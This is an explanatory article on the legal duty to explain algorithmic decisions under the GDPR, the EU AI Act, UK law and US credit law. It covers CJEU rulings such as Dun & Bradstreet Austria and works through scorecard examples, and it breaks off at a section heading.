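# Legal duties to explain algorithms, and why generative models make them hard to meet

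## What does it mean to owe someone an explanation of an algorithm's output?

Many laws require an organisation to give reasons when a computer program has made, or helped to make, a decision about a person. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, names two such laws, the Fair Credit Reporting Act in the United States and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds more such requirements. An algorithm here is any procedure a computer follows to turn information into a result, called its output. The output may be a number, a yes or no, or several pages of text.

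For a long time, the standard case was the credit scorecard, a table of points. People chose the inputs, the weight of each input and the cutoff, and a lender could explain a refusal by reading down the table. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT have no such table. This raises the separate questions of whether the law now requires less than it did and whether anyone can still provide what it requires.

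### One refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a crude rule to decide who gets a loan. It gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 15 points for each missed payment in the past year, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment scores 15, so the bank turns her down.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose that an explanation should help the affected person understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result next time. They suggest a counterfactual explanation, which states how the input would have had to differ for the result to change. In their example, a lender refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the applicant at £45,000.

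The same statement happens to be correct for the crude rule, since 45 minus 15 is 30. It is also correct that she would have scored 30 on her present salary with no missed payment. Researchers use the word recourse for something the affected person can do to obtain a different decision. Here she could get a 50% pay rise or wait until the missed payment is more than a year old, and waiting is more realistic. Wachter and colleagues allow for this, and note that the smallest change to the input is not always the most helpful one to report. It also matters whether the person can change that input at all.

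Now suppose the missed payment never happened and the bank has mixed up her file with somebody else's. She then needs to see the data, because advice on how to improve won't help her. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, treats an account of which data went into a decision as a separate type of explanation. Such an account lets the person object if some of the data was wrong or irrelevant, or if something important was missing. The guidance is part of the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which has been under review since a new UK data law passed in June 2025.

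Contesting a decision can involve more than correcting the file. She might accept every figure and still think that 15 points is an absurd penalty for one late bill. To argue that, she needs the reasoning as well as the data, and she needs somebody to argue with, which is why the ICO also asks organisations to say who is accountable for the system and how to get a human to review the result. Consumer advocates focus mainly on this ability to contest decisions. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people who cannot see why a decision went against them cannot challenge it when it is unfair, discriminatory or wrong. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium, similarly says in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. On this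 view, an explanation is a means to exercise other rights, so a vague one is inadequate even if it is accurate.

The applicant cares about one file, but a regulator has to ask whether the rule treats a hundred thousand files lawfully. Phillips and colleagues point out that what counts as a good explanation depends on the audience. A developer wants help finding faults, while a regulator wants to know whether the system meets the legal requirements. Wachter and colleagues hold that none of their three aims depends on explaining a system's internal logic. That is plausible for the applicant, who can do a good deal with two correct counterfactuals, but counterfactuals help a regulator much less. Every refused customer could receive a correct letter even if nobody had ever checked whether the 15-point penalty for missed payments was justified, or whether it fell mainly on one group of people.

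### Four things called transparency

The word "transparency" causes much confusion because it covers at least four different things. The AI Act provides for all of them, for different people.

The refused applicant would recognise only one of them as an explanation, the one in Article 86. In the European Commission's published text of the Act, this article entitles a person to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The duty falls on the deployer, the body that uses the system in its own work, here the bank. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's European federation, confirms that judging people's creditworthiness is among them.

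Describing a system is different from explaining one of its outputs. Under Article 13, the provider, meaning the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must give the deployer, here the bank, instructions for use. These set out the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe any features that help to explain the system's output. The bank could learn from these instructions how often the system errs across all borrowers and still be unable to explain its output for a particular borrower.

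Technical documentation is more detailed, but it isn't written for the applicant either. Article 11 requires the provider to write it so that authorities can assess whether the system complies with the Act. The long list of required contents in Annex IV includes the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, where the training data came from, and signed and dated test reports. An official with that file might learn a great deal about how the company built the system, but might still be unable to say why a particular applicant didn't get a loan.

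The last form of disclosure is a label, which tells people that AI is present but gives no reasons for its output. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes these disclosure duties. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Deployers must label deepfakes and some published text on matters of public interest. The chatbot rule doesn't cover systems that have no direct contact with people. Credit models usually work without such contact, so an applicant could be assessed by one without ever seeing an Article 50 notice.

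According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the labelling rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. The requirements for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, including Articles 11 and 13, do not apply until 2 December 2027.

The ICO makes a coarser distinction that is useful beyond Britain. Process-based explanations show that an organisation followed good practice in building and running a system, while outcome-based explanations describe what happened in a particular case. A company can produce extensive process-based explanations without ever explaining an individual outcome.

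### Predictive and generative models

A person made up the three numbers in the bank's rule. Most modern systems get their numbers, called parameters, by training. Developers run a model on a large set of examples and adjust its parameters a little at a time until its outputs come closer to the ones they want.

A predictive model turns a fixed set of inputs about a case, called features, into one score or class. Income and the number of missed payments are examples of features. A generative model produces open-ended content such as text or images. Large language models are the most relevant kind here. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text that a user or a company gives the model to work from is called the prompt.

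| | Predictive model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The same features for every applicant | A prompt with any content: a form, bank statements, an email, instructions |
| What comes out | One score or class, such as an 8% chance of default | Text: a recommendation, a summary, a letter to the customer |
| Who chose the target | The lender's analysts, who decided what counts as a default and which past loans to learn from | The developer chose the training targets; whoever writes the prompt sets the task |

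That last row matters more than it may seem to. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) describes predicting how likely a word is, given the words around it, as the theme common to all language models. Developers train a model, typically with billions of parameters, to do this on a very large body of text, then adjust it using examples and judgements from people. No one has to decide what a good borrower looks like during this process, and the bank brings up lending only afterwards, in the prompt.

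*Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, observes that people could often explain an older model's results through fixed features or rules, but that it is much less clear what form an explanation should take when a model generates text by probability. This leaves less to point to when a customer asks for a reason. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for its recommendation, but Herrera cautions that a fluent answer does not yet explain why the model gave it.

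The two kinds overlap somewhat. A bank can have a language model output a single number from 0 to 100, which will look like a credit score. But the model's input is still open-ended, and the number may depend on anything in the prompt, including the applicant's spelling.

### Easy to understand, true, useful

Phillips and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or to the process behind it. They deliberately left quality out of the definition. An explanation can be local, covering one particular output, or global, covering how the system behaves in general. For the crude lending rule, the rule itself is the global explanation, and "30 minus 15 is 15, and you needed 30" is a local one.

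That rule is also readable as it stands. Nobody can read a network with millions of parameters this way, so people turn to post-hoc explanation, which means computing an explanation after the fact. Often a second piece of software does this by feeding the model chosen inputs and observing how the outputs change. Conveniently, it may need no knowledge of the model's insides, but the explanation and the decision then come from different calculations and can disagree.

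Researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, meaning how accurately it describes what produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and neither guarantees the other.

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that it refused her because she has lived at her address for less than a year. She easily understands this explanation, but it is false. When she reaches the full year two months later and reapplies, the bank refuses her again, because the missed payment is still recent enough to lower her score by 15 points and the rule doesn't use her address. Suppose instead that the bank writes that her score was 15 and the cutoff was 30. This is true, but it doesn't tell her which facts she could check, dispute or change.

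A bank that uses a trained network could send a customer a letter listing every parameter, which would be true but useless. Wachter and colleagues were already writing about networks with more than ten million parameters, and compared that number with the roughly seven items a person can hold in working memory.

The false letter is probably worse than the useless one, because the applicant with the useless letter at least knows that she has learned nothing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge will act on it.

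An explanation can also be faithful but untrue. In the example of the mixed-up file, "You had a missed payment" faithfully explains the refusal, because the rule did count one, but the applicant had not missed a payment. Herrera uses a separate term, truthfulness, for agreement with the facts outside the model. A faithful explanation can expose a false input, which is much of its value to someone who wants to contest a decision.

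A short explanation can still be a good one. Phillips and colleagues point out that adding detail can make an explanation less clear, and give the example of a tornado alert that tells people to take action. The alert rightly leaves out why the forecasters issued it, because the reader has a minute to get to the basement. A loan applicant has more time and different needs. Human explanations are the obvious benchmark for an algorithm's, but the same report finds that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable, so a human loan officer who gives a reason may be guessing too.

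It is fairly easy to test whether an explanation is plausible, because one can ask its readers. Testing whether it is faithful is much harder. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, explains that researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests that make different assumptions. The results can change with the task and the model, and the thesis describes how to validate faithfulness as an open problem. A bank that sends an explanation of a language model's output may therefore have no settled way to show that the explanation reflects how the model produced that output.

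## What must be explained under European and British law?

In the European Union, the duty to explain an individual decision comes mainly from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. The duty falls on the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data. Four articles are relevant, along with one recital, a passage in the preamble that helps courts interpret the articles but is not binding by itself.

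### Four articles and a recital

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred court decisions that assess someone's behaviour from resting on automated processing alone.

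A controller may still fully automate such a decision if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 doesn't mention an explanation.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Rijo recounts that the EU's data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement has to be meaningful. A loan decision made with a model therefore still falls under Article 22 unless the loan officer really weighs the case instead of approving whatever the model recommends.

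Articles 13(2)(f), 14(2)(g) and 15(1)(h) require the controller to disclose that it takes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, as credit agencies usually do. Article 15 sets out the right of access, so it applies when the person asks.

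Recital 71 goes further and lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards a person should have. The GDPR's clearest statement of a right to an explanation is therefore in its recitals, which aren't binding, and this started a long argument.

### Did the GDPR create a right to an explanation?

Goodman and Flaxman wrote in *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016) that the EU's new General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would effectively let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), a paper on the same regulation. They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision, and held that the GDPR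 guarantees only the general explanation.

They had good textual grounds. The legislators had dropped the explanation from an earlier draft of Article 22. Articles 13 and 14 also require controllers to provide the information when they obtain the data, which is usually before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 repeats their wording, so it was hard to see how it could demand more.

Selbst and Powles argued in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. At a minimum, it should let that person use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

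A general description for the refused loan applicant might be that the bank considers income and payment history. A specific explanation would add that the bank took 15 points off her score for one missed payment, and only that detail would show her that the bank had somebody else's missed payment in her file.

The main question was therefore whether Article 15 adds anything to Articles 13 and 14. Radtke argues in *Right to explanation* that it must, because an access request would be pointless if it produced the same general description the person already had. The controller can also be more specific once it has taken a decision. Radtke adds that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had already read Article 15 this way in a case about the recipients of a person's data.

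### Who takes the decision when a credit agency supplies the score?

The CJEU first had to decide who owes the information. In the case behind its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), a bank had refused a woman a loan because of a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but wouldn't say which information it had used or how it had weighted it. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

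If that were right, she couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA, which did know, hadn't made the decision. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision when the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it, a phrase Rijo quotes. SCHUFA and its competitors could therefore owe explanations to people who had never been their customers.

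### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, ended the dispute over the right to an explanation. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, referred to as CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more, but lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Federal Administrative Court found that she could not have understood from this answer how the agency had arrived at her score.

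That judgment was final, but the agency sent CK no new information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, nevertheless decided that the agency had already complied. CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency would have to hand over.

The expert asked for a lot:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
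- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance where one age band ends and the next begins

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this.

The score that the agency disclosed to CK showed very good credit standing, yet the agency had concluded from its profiling that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month. The information it gave her therefore did not explain the refusal. The Vienna court pointed out that a right to information would be worthless if controllers could provide incorrect information. In February 2022 it referred the case to the CJEU, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and then ruled on 27 February 2025.

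### What the Court required

The CJEU began by comparing the wording of the GDPR's language versions. Where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch uses a word for useful, the Romanian one for relevant and the Spanish one for significant. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech text uses a word that means procedure and the Polish one that means principles. The Court combined these as well, and held that a person can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a specific result.

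The Court's main argument was that an explanation serves people's rights to state their point of view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court then cited recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result. This is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued. The Court based the right on the binding article and used the recital only as support, which answers the objection that recitals create no rights.

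The words "actually applied" legally require an explanation to be faithful to the calculation that produced the decision. An agency has not complied if it clearly describes a calculation with equal weights but a different calculation produced the refusal. The Court applied this requirement to CK's case. If the actual profiling had produced a different result from the one the agency told her about, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the actual result.

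The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so the Court held that a controller can't comply just by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail. An ordinary person would understand neither. The expert's formula would therefore not have been enough. Radtke reads the judgment as meaning that disclosing the algorithm is neither necessary nor sufficient.

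Under paragraph 61 of the judgment, a person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used and how, and the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of the duty to explain. The CJEU made no exception for controllers that don't understand their own systems. The explanation must be both brief and accurate, which is easy enough with a scorecard. But if nobody can read the model, a brief explanation may leave out or distort what happened, and an accurate one may be far too long.

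Under paragraph 62, the Vienna court could find it sufficient, for profiling like the agency's, to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, in 2017. That same year, two of them also denied that the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. Radtke expects counterfactuals to become useful to controllers well beyond this case.

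Relying on that paragraph alone is risky for controllers, because the CJEU said only that a national court "could" accept such an answer. CK's own case shows why one might not be enough. If the agency had told her that the operator would have accepted her at a different address, she would have learned something useful, but she still wouldn't know why she was refused despite a very good score.

The CJEU did not give every refused customer a right to everything on the expert's list. It pointed out that people can already check their own data under another part of Article 15. Disclosing other people's scores raises a separate problem, because those people have data protection rights too.

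### Trade secrets

Credit agencies had relied heavily on trade secrecy, and Austrian law supported them by generally excluding access where an answer would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A controller that wants to withhold something because it is a trade secret or contains other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person gets to see.

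Because of trade secrets, the person may still receive only part of the material, or none of the formula. But the company no longer decides this alone, and somebody independent can examine the calculation. That independent check is probably the best protection against an explanation that sounds right but is false, since the customer can seldom detect one without help.

### Austria after the judgment

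The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the trade association for financial service providers less than two weeks after the judgment. It said it would apply a high standard from then on. Answers had to concern the individual case, and a general description of how credit scoring works would probably not be enough. It also reminded companies that they could be fined for failing to answer properly.

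The courts soon followed. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that on 28 May 2025 the Federal Administrative Court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The facts were similar to those in CK's case. In 2018 the agency sent the complainant a three-page reply denying that it took automated decisions at all. It emerged only in court that the agency had sent scores for him to other companies in 2016 and 2018. The agency invoked trade secrets without saying exactly what was secret, and it never submitted the material, despite the court's repeated requests.

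The authority then went beyond explanations. The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb (2025) had complained about the credit agency KSV1870, whose automated rating had kept a man from getting an energy supply contract. In September 2025 the authority found the rating unlawful and prohibited the agency from producing such ratings of him without his consent. The agency and the energy company also had to give him a comprehensible explanation. Similarly, in Germany, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a court told the data protection authority that it could not decline to act against SCHUFA, but let it choose the measures.

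Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand an explanation. The case began when a mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in April 2019. Such companies use these scores to decide whether a customer may pay by invoice or in instalments, and a bad score can lead to an automatic refusal. A lower court held that this was enough for the man to demand an explanation from the credit agency. The agency objected that it did not owe one merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision.

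On 11 June 2026 the court agreed with the agency and overturned the judgment, because the lower court had never established that anyone had taken an automated decision about this man. The possibility of one was not enough. In Germany, OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an appeal court's ruling on Article 22, makes the same distinction.

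This follows from the text, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to decisions under Article 22, but it makes things harder for customers. A customer who is offered only payment in advance may not know whether software or a clerk decided this, or whether the shop treats everyone alike. They can ask the shop, which has to disclose any automated decisions of its own. But they may have to pursue the shop before they can get an answer from the agency that knows how the score was produced.

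### The AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive

Two newer EU laws depend less on the word "solely". Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if an employee makes the final choice. The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) applies to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, and its Article 18(8) covers every creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

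| Provision | Trigger | Who owes it | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A request from someone subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Supplying a high-risk system | The provider | Instructions that let the deployer interpret the output |
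| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The deployer | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data | The lender | An explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision |

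Suppose an employee of the bank in the loan example reads the model's score and the applicant's file, then decides. If she really exercises her own judgement, the bank may owe no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). It would still owe one under the Directive, because a computer processed the applicant's data to produce the score. The applicant could also give their own view and ask the bank to review both the assessment and the decision.

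Under the AI Act, the bank may depend on a software company for its answer. Article 13 requires the company, as provider, to design the system so that the bank, as deployer, can interpret its output. But the instructions must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable". If the system has no such features, the instructions will contain little for the bank to pass on.

It is debatable what Article 86 adds to the GDPR. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke thinks the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment leaves it little to add, apart from information on the AI system's role in the decision. He sees hardly any difference in scope between the two rights, because nearly every AI decision about a person involves processing personal data. But the GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions, so the difference seems larger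 than he suggests. Article 86 should matter most where a human takes part, for instance when a recruiter reads a system's ranking of candidates and then chooses. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study of cases from across the EU, also finds that Article 86 leaves many legal questions open, and draws on existing GDPR case law to help answer them.

### Did the postponement move Article 86?

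The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It delayed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, including Article 13 in Section 2, until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

Formally, the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act already applies. The article is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and the new regulation neither amends it nor changes its date of application. A recital confirms that the Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same general date and lists the Chapter III sections among the postponed parts.

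It is much less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It concerns the output of "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no high-risk systems exist in law before December 2027. Its customer could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that Article 86 refers to the list directly.

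The transitional rule in Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. As the European Parliament and Council reworded it, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems changes significantly after it. The Act counts deployers as operators, so the rule, read literally, means that a bank using a credit model today owes no explanation under Article 86, and still would not in 2028 if the model stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

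A customer could object that this was not the purpose of the rule. The recital on the grace period is about letting providers keep selling an existing type of system without new certification, and doesn't mention explanations to the people affected. This is a fair argument, but the rule's fairly plain wording is against it. Until a court decides, someone who wants an explanation would do better to rely on the GDPR or, for a consumer loan, on the Directive. Even if Article 86 does apply now, deployers have to comply without the instructions, which providers don't owe them until December 2027.

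### Britain, and a proposal to change Article 22

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and has since loosened it. Rijo reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations used to need one of the three exceptions to make significant automated decisions. Now they may generally make them if they provide safeguards, and stricter limits remain only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

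Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Article 22B sets the limits for sensitive data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to give people information about solely automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation.

The change makes it easier to automate a decision but keeps a duty to provide information about it. Article 22C requires only "information", which could mean less than an explanation. The British right of access also still includes "meaningful information about the logic involved", the wording that the CJEU interpreted in CK's case. British courts may take that judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so it is uncertain whether a British applicant can insist on being told the procedure and principles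 actually applied.

The EU may move partly in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which fully automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The proposal would also let controllers refuse access requests made for purposes unrelated to data protection, which could affect people who want an explanation to prepare a lawsuit.

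This proposal is separate from the one that postponed parts of the AI Act and was unlikely to move as fast. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Datenschutzbehörde estimated that Parliament and Council would negotiate for at least two to three years, because the plan went far beyond technical adjustments. In October 2026, Rijo still described Article 22 in its original form, as a restriction on such decisions.

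### Two fines

datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company's software had refused credit card applications, and customers who asked why got boilerplate answers. This is about as close as enforcement has come to penalizing a company for a bad explanation alone.

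The Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest fine so far, on Uber. The fine was €824,990,000, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case. The case began in 2020 with a complaint by a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Uber's systems had suspended drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently closed accounts for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part in these decisions. The effects were significant enough for Article 22 because a driver with a blocked account can't earn anything from the platform.

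According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the regulator found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber violated the ban on fully automated decisions and also failed to inform drivers adequately. Because the fine covers both breaches, it does not show how large the penalty for a missing explanation alone would be.

Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews. If the courts accept that those reviews were meaningful, the decisions fall outside Article 22, and the duty to explain their logic under Article 15(1)(h) does not apply.

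## How did explanation work for credit scorecards under United States law?

American lenders have had to tell refused applicants the reasons for the refusal since 1977, four decades before the GDPR applied. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress amended the act to add race, religion, age and other grounds, along with the right to a statement of reasons.

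### A statement of specific reasons

Under the U.S. Code's *Equal Credit Opportunity* provisions, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it takes "adverse action", it must also give the applicant a statement of reasons. Adverse action includes refusing or revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing arrangement, and refusing to lend in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. The lender can send the reasons straight away or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. The statement meets the legal requirement "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

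Regulation B contains the detailed rules. The Federal Reserve wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, took it over in 2011. Its section on refusals, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires the lender to state its principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so a letter stating only "your score was 15 and the cutoff was 30" would be unlawful.

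The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe "the factors actually considered or scored", which is close to the European Court's "actually applied". The lender must disclose a principal reason even if it looks odd. For example, a lender that denies a loan because of the age of the applicant's car has to say so in the letter. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

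In other ways American law requires less than European law. A lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant learns which factors counted against her, but not how much each one mattered.

The duty covers human decisions too. If a loan officer refuses an application, the reasons must come from what the officer actually reviewed. If a scorecard rejected the application before the officer assessed it, the reasons must come from the scorecard. An American lender can't avoid giving reasons by adding a human to the process, whereas in Europe meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

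### The form, and what a credit score adds

Many lenders don't have to invent any wording. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample letters, and the main one is a checklist of 23 reasons plus a line for "other". The reasons include:

- income insufficient for the amount requested
- length of employment
- limited credit experience
- delinquent past or present obligations with others
- number of recent inquiries on the credit report

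A lender may not simply tick the closest reason on a form. If it considers only bank references, it has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would lead the applicant to collect references that the lender ignores.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a second set of disclosures when a lender has relied on a credit agency's report. The lender must name the agency and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of importance. The list is limited to four factors, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them.

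The key factors and the principal reasons can differ. Card balances might have lowered an applicant's credit score, while the lender refused her because her income was too low for the loan. Under the commentary, listing the key factors therefore does not satisfy the ECOA.

The sample letters also include a statement that the credit agency "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the reasons for it. SCHUFA made much the same argument in Germany. The argument does applicants less harm in the United States, because the lender must give the reasons either way and the FCRA requires the lender to disclose the main factors behind the score.

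Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that FCRA notices also cover insurance and employment decisions. The rights that come with a notice depend on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a refused borrower's rental history. If the lender got it from a credit agency, she can get a free copy of her report and dispute it. If it came from another outside source, such as her landlord, the sample form offers her only the right to ask what kind of information it was.

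### From points to reasons

A points-based scorecard makes the principal reasons easy to find. Suppose a card issuer's scorecard has three factors and a cutoff of 200. An applicant gets 90 of a possible 120 points for payment history, 35 of 100 for card balances and 60 of 80 for account age. Her total is 185, so the issuer refuses her.

The issuer can find the reasons by subtracting her points for each factor from the maximum. She is 30 points short on payment history, 65 on balances and 20 on account age. Each factor has a short standard statement, called a reason code, and the issuer's software prints the codes from the largest shortfall to the smallest, starting with "Balances too high."

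Fifteen more points for balances would bring her to 200 and reverse the decision, which the issuer can confirm by adding up the points again. Fifteen more for payment history or account age would do the same. She may be able to pay down a card this month but can't speed up the aging of her accounts, and the ranking doesn't reflect that difference. The issuer also doesn't have to tell her that she needs 15 points, so she could pay off enough to gain 10, reapply, and receive the same letter.

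### Short compared with whom?

The commentary describes two methods, both of which use an average as the baseline rather than the maximum. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff. The lender may also use another method if the results are substantially similar.

The table applies all three baselines to the same applicant, using invented averages. The baseline is in brackets.

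| Factor | Her points | Shortfall from the maximum | Shortfall from the average applicant | Shortfall from those who barely passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 90 | 30 (120) | 22 (112) | 7 (97) |
| Card balances | 35 | 65 (100) | 17 (52) | 13 (48) |
| Account age | 60 | 20 (80) | 1 (61) | None (57) |
| Total | 185 | 115 (300) | 40 (225) | 17 (202) |

Her main problem is her balances if she is compared with the maximum, but her payment history if she is compared with the average applicant. If she is compared with people who barely passed, her main problem is again her balances, and account age no longer counts against her because she did better on it than they did.

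Comparing scores with the maximum exaggerates any factor with many available points that few people earn. Hardly anyone in this example gets close to 100 for balances, so her shortfall of 65 does little to explain why other people got the card and she didn't. The comparison with people who barely passed seems the most useful to her, because it shows what separated her from them. But a lender may use either average, so two lenders with identical scorecards could lawfully send her accurate letters with different first reasons.

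So even for the simplest model, the "principal reason" depends partly on a choice somebody made outside the model. The sample letter for credit scoring contains a hint of this, because it introduces the reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants" without specifying which other applicants.

### Why it worked

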